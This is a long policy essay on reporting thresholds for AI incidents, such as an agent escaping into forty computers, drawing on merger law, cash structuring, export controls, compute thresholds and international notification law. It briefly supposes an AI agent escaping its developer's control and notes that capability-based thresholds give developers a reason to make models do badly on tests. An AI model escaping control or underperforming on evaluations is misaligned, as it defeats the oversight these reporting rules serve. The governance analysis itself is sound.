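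The closest allegation came in March 2026, when Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia suggesting that it might have arranged a deal to avoid notifying competition authorities. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) explains that Nvidia took a nonexclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a maker of AI chips, and agreed to hire its key employees instead of buying the company. Apparently for that reason, the companies did not file a notification. The letter does not establish Nvidia's motives, but the case shows how a company can avoid a notification duty by changing a deal's legal form, without lowering its price.

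### Aggregation clauses

Drafters usually counter splitting to stay below a threshold with an aggregation clause. The clause for cash transactions, eCFR's *Aggregation*, is quite narrow. A bank must treat several transactions as one if it "has knowledge" that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in or out during one business day. A bank's domestic branches count as a single institution, and weekend deposits count towards the next business day.

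Bank staff can apply most of this clause with a calculator, but it misses the customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday. Adding up deposits over a longer period would catch that customer, along with many shopkeepers who go to the bank twice a week. The drafters kept the clause simple and left the harder cases to the offence of structuring, which depends on the customer's purpose.

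Even the simple clause depends on what "the bank" knows. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation* deals with a customer who gave cash to one agent of a money-transfer company and $7,000 more to another agent on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, though the company knew about both. An AI developer could have the same problem if its security team recorded one escape and its research team another.

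California's SB 53 has aggregation clauses for deciding which developers it covers, but none for adding up incidents. The law adds the computing used for later fine-tuning to that used in the original training run, and it combines a developer's revenue with its affiliates' to determine whether the developer is large enough to need a published safety framework.

A drafter could write an aggregation clause as a rule, for instance by combining all escapes by the same model within 30 days. Three escapes into 80 computers each would then count as one escape into 240. But the clause would also combine unrelated accidents, and it would miss a second escape on day 31 or one by a slightly updated model. A clause covering incidents with the same root cause, like the one in the EU's rules for banks, avoids these faults, but somebody has to decide what the root cause was, which may be the question engineers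 are least able to answer in the first days after an escape.

### Anti-avoidance clauses

An anti-avoidance clause lets officials disregard how someone has arranged an event. Under Rule 801.90 in American merger law, if companies use a transaction or other device to avoid notification, officials ignore it and apply the law to the substance of the deal. This covers arrangements the drafters never imagined, which no list of aggregation rules could do.

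The drawback of the clause is that a company below the threshold can no longer be sure it doesn't have to notify. If a company licenses technology and hires staff, its lawyers have to predict how an official will later describe the purpose of the arrangement, much as they would under a standard. A company with good commercial reasons for its arrangement may spend money documenting them or file an unnecessary notification. The clause is at least narrower than a trigger such as "serious", because a developer that has done nothing to rearrange an incident can still rely on the numerical threshold.

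For emergencies, timing is a bigger weakness. An official can't ask why a developer recorded one escape as four until the official learns about the escape, and by then the owners of the computers have lost their early warning. A penalty might still deter the next developer. It would probably work better if developers had to keep their logs of unreported incidents, since investigators would otherwise have little evidence of purpose. The seizure cases suggest that the logs alone would not be enough to show purpose, because the same pattern can have an innocent explanation.

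### Several measures at once

A trigger with several measures is harder to avoid if meeting any one of them is enough. The 2022 chip rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia had to lower only one figure. Under the 2023 rule, a designer has to stay below both. A drafter could require a report if an agent entered more than 100 computers or stayed in any of them for more than 24 hours. The escaped agent was loose over a weekend, so it would probably meet the second test, though staff might argue about whether it "stayed" in a computer that it entered on Saturday and again on Sunday.

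Each extra measure also catches more events that nobody wanted reported. Drafters then tend to add an exception, often an open-ended test such as whether a chip is marketed for data centres.

Officials can also set a second, lower threshold where they expect evasion. Blankenship (2026), in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, reports that certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico must now report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000. Under a limit like that, Ratzlaf would have needed at least 77 cheques instead of eight to pay his $76,000, and a bank clerk might have noticed. The lower limit makes structuring more laborious, but officials must still judge purpose because people can divide their cash into sums of $900. It also produces many more reports, while Bessent is considering higher limits for banks generally, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury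 Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

### Unpublished thresholds

Keeping a threshold secret stops people from aiming just below it. Secrecy works well enough when officials already have the data and use the threshold to choose which cases to examine, but it works badly for a reporting trigger, because whoever has the duty to report must know the threshold to decide whether to do so. The majority in *Ratzlaf* also invoked the principle that people deserve fair warning of what the law will punish, and a secret threshold gives a developer no such warning.

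Suppose a regulator announced only that the threshold was between 50 and 150 computers, with every number equally likely. A developer whose agent had entered 90 would have a 40% chance of being over it. Its lawyers would be advising on a probability, as they do when the trigger is the word "serious", but they can argue about what "serious" means and could not argue about an undisclosed number. Cautious developers would report everything above 50, making that their real threshold. Others would gradually learn the number by seeing which failures to report the regulator punished.

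The United States and China could agree on a numerical threshold for their channel and keep it confidential. Developers couldn't then structure around it, but the two governments, which have the duty to notify, would still know exactly where it was.

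## Keeping fixed parameters and control lists up to date

A reporting threshold can stop working even if nobody tries to evade it, because technology changes while the number stays the same. Ordinary products improve until they cross the threshold, and officials spend their time on items that no longer worry anyone. People also learn to do the dangerous thing with less of what the threshold measures, so it drops below the threshold. Lists of named items, such as the notifiable diseases in the International Health Regulations, also miss anything that appears after they are drafted.

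Changing the threshold can't fix both faults. Raising it frees the ordinary items from control but lets through more of the dangerous ones, and lowering it does the reverse.

Some numbers go out of date much faster than others. Fifty deaths will be as bad in 2036 as they are now. Inflation slowly reduces the value of a fixed sum of money. The $10,000 threshold in the American cash-reporting rule was worth about as much in 1970 as $80,000 is today. Numbers that describe technology can be out of date within a year or two.

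### Export limits on computers

American export controls on computers show what it takes to keep such a number current. In the 1990s officials rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, a speed calculated from the machine's design. Exporters needed a licence for anything above a limit that depended on the destination. These were the limits for countries such as China, India and Russia:

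| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| Before 1996 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| July 1999 | 6,500 and 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 and 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

From January 1996 to January 2002, the limit for military buyers rose 95-fold, doubling about every 11 months. Presidents could change the limit without new legislation, so the speed of updates was not the main difficulty.

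The reasons for the increases were weaker. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined them repeatedly. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the 1996 increase relied on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its central conclusion, that nobody could control such computers any longer. The study also didn't assess what countries of concern could do with the computers. The government justified later increases similarly, saying the machines had become too widely available to control, but according to GAO it had not clearly explained which security interests the limits protected. Without that explanation, nobody could tell whether a new limit was too high.

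The unit was also a problem, as government experts and industry representatives told GAO that MTOPS was an "outdated and invalid" way to decide which computers needed a licence. It didn't account for new processor designs or for clustering, which means linking many small computers to work as one large one. Twenty computers rated at 1,900 MTOPS each would all have been under the 1996 limit, although together they had up to 38,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because it controlled machines individually. A Commerce Department committee examined three other measures, but none solved the clustering problem.

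The increases of January 2001 and January 2002 were still set in MTOPS. According to IT World Canada's *GAO*, the Bush administration justified the 2002 increase, from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, by forecasting that machines built from 32 Intel processors would flood the market early that year. The administration also argued that the controls could not remain effective because of clustering. GAO replied that the increase was "not adequately justified". By June 2006 the government had switched to a different unit, the weighted teraflop, but GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president's case for the threshold still did not address everything a 1998 law required.

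So officials updated the figure six times in six years but took much longer to replace a unit that their own experts considered invalid.

### What 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ measure

AI laws count the total floating-point operations (FLOPs) used to train a model, whereas MTOPS measured how many operations a computer could do in a second. A FLOP is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers written with a fractional part.

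Developers can estimate the total number of training operations before they start. For most language models, it is about six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

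The American figure of 10²⁶ comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report larger training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws inspired by it still use the figure, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The EU's lower figure of 10²⁵ dates from the 2023 negotiations on the AI Act. The European Commission says the law set it "initially" to capture the most advanced models. GPT-4, the leading model at the time, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ to train.

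Both numbers are proxies for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and neither marks a level at which models are known to become dangerous. Researchers who have proposed international limits on AI training disagree widely about where to set them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures. The levels above which those four would prohibit training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a thousandfold difference.

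Counting the models above each threshold is hard because many developers don't publish how much compute they used for training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, identified 33 published models at or above 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025 and another 22 that it couldn't confidently rule out. It estimated the compute for some models from their test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model trained with 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, the method gave an estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵, which wrongly put it above the European threshold of 10²⁵.

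Far fewer models have passed 10²⁶. The first known one was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with low and high scenarios of 61 and 528 for 2030. Sexton's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (2026) still put the number at "only a handful" in May 2026, though it relied on Epoch's 2025 work. For the European threshold, Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028.

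### Who is covered, and what counts as an emergency

Computing thresholds determine which developers have duties, but not which events are emergencies. If the escaped agent's developer has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, California's notification duty applies to it, but that figure doesn't help determine whether entering forty computers is serious enough to report.

A badly placed threshold can still cause missed events, because a developer outside the law doesn't have to report anything. If the developer had never trained or started to train a model above 10²⁶ operations, it would have no duty under SB 53 even if the agent had killed someone. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below California's threshold, although tests by a US government centre found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

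If the threshold is set too low, more companies have to check unusual events against the trigger, including many whose models are years behind the most advanced ones.

### The European presumption of systemic risk

The EU's threshold is more flexible than the American ones. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a formal warning from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

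A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The threshold is therefore an easy way to settle most cases, and a standard remains available for the rest. Sexton points out that California and New York cannot designate a model that falls below their threshold.

Crossing 10²⁵ also triggers a duty to notify. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a provider two weeks from when its model meets the condition or when the provider learns that it will. A fixed number suits this trigger much better than it suits an emergency, because a developer can see the threshold coming months ahead. But somebody still has to decide when a planned training run is certain enough to require notification. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose that providers notify when they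 commit resources to a training run, before it starts. They also want clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable certainty.

### Reaching the same capability with less training

The European and American thresholds measure the computing used in training because, when lawmakers chose them, more training was the main way to get a more capable model. Developers now have several other ways, including training a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation) and fine-tuning an existing model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

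Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to train a model. OpenAI's GPT-5 would have taken about 10²⁷ operations to train had it followed the trend of earlier GPT models. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, it instead used less computing in its main training stage than its predecessor.

Inference, which means running a model after training, is the largest gap. A model that tries a problem many times, or reasons at length before it answers, can solve problems that would otherwise take a bigger model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10²⁴ in one that uses a lot of inference, though these figures are illustrative, not measured. Inference is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor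 of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level.

California closes part of the gap by counting later fine-tuning, but neither its definition nor the EU's counts inference. Inference would be hard to add because a developer can't know before release how much computing its customers will use to run the model.

Ansari still considers training thresholds useful as a first filter, which seems right. They are crude, but a developer can apply one with simple arithmetic before building anything, which isn't possible with a capability test.

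### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose the largest training runs grow g-fold a year and a legislature sets a threshold r times above today's largest. After t years the largest run will have grown by a factor of gᵗ, so it reaches the threshold when gᵗ = r. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln r / ln g

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts g at about 5 for leading language models since 2020, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 6.

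| Threshold relative to today's largest run | g = 4 | g = 5 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times higher | 6 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| 10 times higher | 20 months | 17 months | 15 months |
| 100 times higher | 40 months | 34 months | 31 months |

Raising a threshold tenfold therefore extends its useful life by less than a year and a half at the central estimate. Uncertainty about g matters less than one might expect.

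The formula can be checked against the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which is 4.8 times the estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so at fivefold annual growth a model should have crossed the threshold about a year later. Grok-3 crossed it after 23 months, but with an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 22 times the GPT-4 estimate, which matches fivefold annual growth over 23 months. The trend held, but the highest known compute total rose in jumps. The formula therefore gives a legislature a rough estimate of how long a threshold will last, which could easily be off by a year.

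If the largest training run grows fivefold each year and changing the threshold takes three years, the threshold has to start at 125 times the size of the largest current run (5³) to avoid being overtaken before the next revision. It would cover no models in the meantime. A legislature that revises slowly therefore has to accept either a threshold that covers no models at first or one that covers many later.

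Efficiency gains have the opposite effect. If the computing needed for some dangerous ability is now 10 times the threshold and falls by two-thirds each year, models with that ability will start to fall below the threshold in about two years (ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1).

How the threshold should change therefore depends on its purpose. If lawmakers want to watch the newest and least familiar models, they should raise it about fivefold a year. If they are worried about a particular ability, such as helping to make a weapon, they should lower it threefold a year on these assumptions. After two years, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of 225. Reviewers who only ask whether 10²⁵ is "outdated" can't choose between these policies, much as GAO couldn't judge the limits on computers without knowing what they were for.

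### Revision by states and officials

The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and on civilian goods with military uses, revises its control lists every year. Members agree on each change by consensus and then put it into their own law. Consensus gives the lists wide acceptance, but it also lets any member block a change. Agreement became much harder after Russia, a member, invaded Ukraine in 2022. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment alongside like-minded countries, without waiting for the whole group.

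The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster procedure for changing its schedules, the lists of chemicals that states must declare and let inspectors check. Amending the convention itself requires a special conference and then ratification. A change to the schedules needs neither if the executive council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days.

States first changed the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules after somebody used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding such agents that October. Russia objected and made its own proposal, so the matter went to the full conference, which adopted versions of both in November 2019. The changes took effect in June 2020, 20 months after the first proposal. That is quick for a treaty with more than 190 members, but the largest AI training runs grow about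 15-fold in that time.

The EU's AI Act provides a quicker method. It requires the Commission to amend the Act's computing threshold "when necessary" by delegated act, a legal measure that the Commission adopts alone. The European Parliament or the member states can block the measure, normally within three months. Because the procedure is fast and elected bodies keep a veto, it is probably the best of these methods on paper.

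The Commission hasn't used it for the threshold. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission was preparing to brief governments on an update. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that a review was among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The figure was still 10²⁵ in the text of July 2026. "When necessary" is a standard,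 and the Commission is the first to judge whether it has been met.

California instead requires a review on a fixed schedule. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Training compute does well on the first two criteria but poorly on the third, because Epoch's estimates can be far off.

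The department can only recommend changes to the definitions. Earlier drafts of SB 53 let the state's attorney general change them directly, but the final law leaves that to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. This is more democratic and probably slower. The annual review covers who must report but not the definition of a "critical safety incident", so California has no timetable for reconsidering what they must report.

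### Revision by formula

Lawmakers could avoid having to keep revising a threshold by writing automatic adjustments into the law. American merger law does this with its notification thresholds, which change each year with the size of the economy. An AI law could multiply its computing threshold by five every January.

Mistakes in the growth rate would compound. A threshold that rose fivefold a year would be 125 times higher after three years, but the largest runs might have grown only 64-fold (at 4 times a year) or as much as 216-fold (at 6 times). If several developers trained new models with less compute, as happened with GPT-5, the threshold could rise above every model. Merger law can follow official statistics, but nobody publishes official figures on training runs.

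A relative limit rises as developers train larger models. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would capture 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number above any fixed threshold would grow faster each year.

But a developer then needs to know how much computing its largest competitor has used, which may be secret. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish one reference number every six months. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest measuring capability in a similar way, by combining a model's scores on many tests into one number, comparing it with a reference model chosen by the regulator, and updating the method every six months. This would catch efficient models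 that a computing threshold misses, but it would also give developers a reason to do badly on the tests. The study includes measures against that.

Another flaw of relative limits is that a model can drop out of incident reporting even though it is no safer and people may still be using it. If the record grows fivefold a year, a model that matches it today will be more than a factor of ten below the record after 17 months. To prevent this, a drafter would have to provide that a model, once covered, stays covered.

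An expiry date on a numerical threshold forces lawmakers to decide whether to keep it, because it lapses unless they renew it. But a lapse could leave no duty to notify at all. In the United States, a law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats expired at the end of September 2025, during a budget dispute, and Congress didn't revive it until November. A notification law could avoid such a gap by falling back on an open test, such as whether an incident is "serious", if lawmakers don't renew the threshold in time.

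### Revision between rivals

Washington and Beijing have no legislature above them and no equivalent of the Commission, so either can block any change to a shared list. The default when they fail to agree therefore matters more than how fast they could act if they did. An expiry date lets a government that dislikes the duty wait for it to lapse. Automatic indexing makes obstruction harder, because the number keeps changing unless both governments agree to stop it, but it would need a growth rate that both trust.

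A computing threshold would be especially awkward for the United States and China. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have covered American developers and missed DeepSeek, so Beijing would have had little reason to lower it. A relative limit would require each side to reveal the size of its largest training run, or both to rely on outside estimates that can be wrong by a factor of two or more.

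Two governments could leave computing power out of their notification trigger. Their channel is for incidents, and they can agree that each will report an agent that enters computers in the other's territory without defining a frontier developer. A trigger based on effects would also need fewer revisions, though it would still need some. For example, if agents become fast enough to enter a thousand computers in a minute, a threshold of 100 computers will cover incidents that engineers stop almost at once.

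New kinds of incident would still have to be added to the list, and the chemical weapons procedure seems the most promising model. A proposed item would take effect after 90 days unless the other government objected, and existing items would stay in force even if it did. The Novichok case suggests a way to get past an objection, since Russia accepted the Western proposal when the conference also adopted a Russian one. China might similarly accept an item that Washington wanted in exchange for one on escaped American AI agents.

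## "Significant harm" and the freedom not to report

A trigger without figures or lists needs far less updating. Partly for this reason, the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers that drafts and codifies international law, kept the open phrase "significant transboundary harm" in its 2001 articles on hazardous activities. But the phrase also gives a government considerable discretion to decide that it has nothing to report.

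### The Commission's articles

The International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) sets out 19 articles, with commentary, on lawful activities, such as running a chemical plant, that involve a risk of significant transboundary harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission recommended that the General Assembly turn the articles into a convention, according to the United Nations' *Law Commission Chairman Sees Prevention as Primary Aim*, but governments have never done so. The articles are therefore not binding by themselves, though some restate duties that already exist in customary law, which comes from what states generally do and accept as binding.

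"Transboundary" is the easy part of the phrase to define. Harm is transboundary if it occurs in another state's territory, or in a place under that state's control, whether or not the two states share a border. "Harm" covers people, property and the environment.

"Significant" is harder to define, and the Commission concedes that the word is "not without ambiguity". Harm has to be more than "detectable" but need not be "serious" or "substantial". It must have a real detrimental effect on something like health, industry, property or agriculture, and that effect must be objectively measurable. But the Commission adds that deciding whether harm is significant involves a value judgement, which can change over time. Suppose a factory makes a neighbour's river 1% saltier. A chemist can measure the change, but whether it is significant depends on who uses the water and how much other people care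 about those users.

On the Commission's scale, "serious" is a higher bar than "significant". Bessent used "serious" in November to describe the US–China channel. The two governments haven't said whether they use the words as the Commission does, but if they do, an incident could cause significant harm and still fall outside the channel.

The requirement of "physical consequences" excludes harm from monetary or social policy. The harm has to follow physically from the nature of the activity, not from a later policy decision. A stockpile of explosives counts because it may explode by accident, not because a government may choose to use it.

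The Commission considered attaching a list of dangerous activities but decided against it. It thought any list would probably be under-inclusive and soon out of date, and that the danger usually depends on how and where people carry out an activity. It noted that states could still write lists into their own laws and agreements.

Article 17 requires the state where an activity takes place to notify any state likely to be affected by an emergency "without delay and by the most expeditious means", which the Commission takes to mean immediately upon learning of the emergency. The word "significant" applies only indirectly, because the emergency has to concern an activity that already carries a risk of significant harm. A government that does not want to notify can therefore argue either that the activity never carried that risk or that the event was not an emergency. The commentary mentions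 the seriousness of the harm and the suddenness of the event, but gives no measure of either.

### Three cases about rivers

The International Court of Justice has examined the threshold most closely in three disputes over rivers. All three concerned planned works rather than emergencies, but they show who first decides whether the threshold is met and how strictly the Court reviews that decision.

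*Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (International Court of Justice, 2010) concerned two mills that Uruguay had authorised on a river it shares with Argentina. A 1975 treaty left the first assessment of such plans to a joint commission, which Uruguay had to inform. The commission had 30 days to decide "on a preliminary basis" whether a plan might cause significant damage to the other country. If it thought so, or could not reach a decision, Uruguay had to notify Argentina. The Court found that Uruguay had broken the treaty by issuing the first environmental permits without telling the commission. It rejected Argentina's claim that Uruguay had also failed to prevent pollution, so a state could breach the duty to notify without proof of harm.

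In *Certain Activities and Construction of a Road* (2015), Costa Rica and Nicaragua each complained about the other's works along the San Juan River. The International Court of Justice applied a three-step duty from general international law. A state planning something that could harm a neighbour's environment must first find out whether it carries a risk of significant transboundary harm. If it does, the state must carry out an environmental impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the neighbour where that is necessary to decide on precautions.

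The planning state takes all three steps itself, but the Court did not defer to its answers. Costa Rica said it had made a preliminary assessment of a 160-kilometre road and found no risk, but it produced no evidence of that assessment. The Court looked at the route, which followed the river for 108 kilometres, ran within 100 metres of the water for about half of that stretch, and passed through a protected wetland. It concluded that there had been a risk and that Costa Rica should have assessed it, although Nicaragua failed to prove that the road had done significant harm. The Court then declined to examine whether Costa Rica should also have notified Nicaragua, because Costa Rica had not carried out the assessment that should come before notification.

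Nicaragua won on its dredging of the same river. A Nicaraguan study in 2006 had concluded that the work would not significantly reduce the flow of water into Costa Rica, and experts on both sides later agreed. The Court found no risk, and so no duty to assess or notify. Dugard (2015), in *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard*, objected that the Court had judged the risk in hindsight in the dredging case but not in the road case. In his view, a state must consider the risk when it plans a project, and it should not escape that duty because the project later proves harmless. Another judge, Bhandari (2015), in *Certain Activities and Construction of a Road*, complained that international law offers "almost no guidance" on when an assessment is required.

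The International Court of Justice's *Status and Use of the Silala* (2022) went further in the direction that Dugard disliked. Chile complained that Bolivia had not informed it about works near the Silala, a small river that flows from Bolivia into Chile. The works included a military post, ten small houses, a fish farm, a weir and a bottling plant. Chile had asked for information several times without getting it. In the end Bolivia built only the post and the houses, and nobody ever lived in the houses. The Court held that it would need to ask whether Bolivia had assessed the risk objectively only if somebody first established that there was a risk, and it rejected the complaint because Chile had not even alleged one.

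The parties had also argued about wording. A 1997 convention on rivers requires notice of plans that may have a "significant adverse effect", which the Commission had meant as a lower threshold than "significant harm". The Court acknowledged the difference, said that both phrases refer to "harmful effects of a certain magnitude", and settled on a risk of significant harm. It did not specify the magnitude.

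So a government can't defend its silence before the Court just by showing that it reached its conclusion honestly, because the Court decides for itself whether there was a risk. But a government that never looks has not broken the duty to notify if the Court finds there was no risk. The complaining state must also produce some evidence, which is easy enough for a road beside a river but much harder for an intrusion it hasn't noticed. The Court has found that a state wrongly failed to notify only in *Pulp Mills*, where the treaty gave the preliminary decision to a joint body and required notice if that body could not agree.

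### The argument that vagueness invites silence

These cases raise the worry that, under open triggers, governments leave events unreported that a rule would have made them report. Notifying works against the interests of the government that does it. An open trigger lets that government decide that an event doesn't qualify and defend the decision, which is reviewed late or never.

The best evidence that reporting can harm those who report comes from disease outbreaks. Peru lost an estimated $770 million in food trade and tourism after cholera broke out there in 1991. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days.

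Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, tested whether such costs affect what governments report. They used reports of meningitis that 54 African countries made to the World Health Organization between 1966 and 2002. In 1988, vaccination requirements began for pilgrims to Mecca, which made it more awkward for a country to admit to an outbreak. Laxminarayan and colleagues found that fewer countries reported meningitis after that, especially among those that had earlier reported relatively few cases. They also found that after 1996, when an international scheme began supplying vaccine to countries with outbreaks, more reports came from countries that had previously reported none.

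This is an association over several decades in which much else changed. International rules did not require governments to report meningitis, so those that stayed silent broke no rule. The study therefore shows how governments behave when they are free to choose, much as they would be under an open test that nobody reviews.

Penalties don't always discourage reporting, though. *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) models a government that has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak and must decide whether to reveal it. Reporting may bring both medical help and trade sanctions, but silence is less attractive if trading partners also avoid countries they merely suspect. For example, if a rumour already costs a country $300 million in trade and confirming it would raise the loss to $400 million, reporting costs only another $100 million,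 and foreign help may be worth more than that.

The benefits to a government of notifying others about an AI incident are less obvious. There is no equivalent of a vaccine stockpile to draw on, but the government might get information. If Washington told other governments about the escaped agent, the owners of the forty computers could check their own logs, which might contain evidence missing from the developer's.

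### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

The claim that governments use vague wording to avoid reporting is harder to support. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and Moscow did not warn other countries. Two days later, staff at a Swedish nuclear power station detected contamination that had not come from their own reactors. Swedish officials questioned Moscow, and the Soviet news agency published a short statement that evening. No general treaty obliged the Soviet Union to notify anyone, so a vague trigger did not cause this failure to notify.

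Governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* five months after the Chernobyl explosion. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page on the convention lists 136 parties, including four international organisations. The convention's trigger is part list and part standard. The list names the facilities and activities it covers, beginning with "any nuclear reactor wherever located". The standard requires an actual or possible release across a border that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The convention doesn't define that phrase with a number, although it could have used a radiation dose, which instruments measure well.

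A weakness in the phrase became clear in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. French experts traced it to somewhere between the Volga and the Urals. No government gave notice of an accident, and Russia's state nuclear company denied that its plants had released the material. The amounts that reached western Europe were far too small to hurt anyone. If a Russian plant was the source, as scientists who studied the cloud later thought likely, Moscow could have argued, with some justification from those readings, that the release had no radiological safety significance for any other state, even though other governments would have wanted to know about it.

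But the Russian company didn't make that argument. It denied the facts, and it could have done the same under a rule requiring notice of any release above a stated number of becquerels. The episode shows that the phrase can excuse a failure to report, but it doesn't show that the phrase caused this one.

### Late review and no review

The evidence that review comes late is much stronger. One of the Uruguayan mills had been running for more than two years when the Court ruled in April 2010. According to the American Society of International Law, the Court held that declaring the breach was a sufficient remedy. The ruling on the Costa Rican road came about five years after construction began. Chile asked about the bottling plant and the fish farm in 2012 and got its judgment ten years later.

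Many governments avoid review. The 1986 convention provides for arbitration or a case before the Court, but a state can opt out of both when it joins. Verdragenbank's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, the Dutch government's treaty record, shows that Uzbekistan did so in 2025. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, and they have announced no other judge for their AI channel. A duty to report under that channel would therefore be fully self-judging, because each government would have the final say on whether it had to report.

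### States also hide clear cases

Governments often fail to report events that clearly meet the test, which suggests that vague wording is not the main cause of their silence. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and more than forty sailors died. The need to warn ships about a minefield was obvious without a definition of significant harm. Albania denied knowing about the mines, but the International Court of Justice inferred that it must have known and held that it should have given warning. The International Law Commission cites the case as a source of the duty to notify.

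Fixed lists have not worked much better. Cholera has been on the international list of notifiable diseases since 1951, yet several governments have described cholera outbreaks as "acute watery diarrhoea". A laboratory test can show whether an outbreak is cholera, but only if officials allow testing.

A list can provide a better excuse for not reporting than a standard can. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) describes how health officials in Guangdong told Beijing about a cluster of unusual pneumonia in November 2002. The disease was SARS. The following February, an infected doctor infected at least 16 people during a one-night stay at a Hong Kong hotel, and some of them carried the virus abroad. By May 2003 there were 7,000 cases in 30 countries. The international health rules then in force required notice only of cholera,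 plague and yellow fever, so China did not break them by staying silent early on. Under a test of significant harm to other countries, Beijing would have had to argue that an unknown and sometimes fatal pneumonia was not a significant risk, which would have been difficult by February.

Governments have since added an open test to those rules, but the problem remains. *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks*, a 2009 article in Resources by the same two researchers, warned that governments bound by the revised rules might still withhold news of outbreaks or play them down.

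The SARS case illustrates the best argument for an open test, which is that a government can't be sure how much harm it can leave unreported. If the limit is 100 computers, a government knows it doesn't have to report at 90. Under "significant harm" it can't be sure at 90, or even at 40, as long as someone reviews its decision and might disagree.

Suppose notifying costs a government $1 million, and staying silent costs it $10 million if someone reviews the decision and decides it should have notified. A government that considers only these costs will notify if the chance of a review, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer decides against it, is more than one in ten.

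| Event | Chance that a reviewer disagrees with silence | Expected cost of silence if 20% of decisions are reviewed | If 5% are reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: clearly above the number | 95% | $1.9 million | $0.48 million |
| Rule: harmful, but below the number | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Standard: probably significant | 60% | $1.2 million | $0.3 million |
| Standard: borderline | 40% | $0.8 million | $0.2 million |

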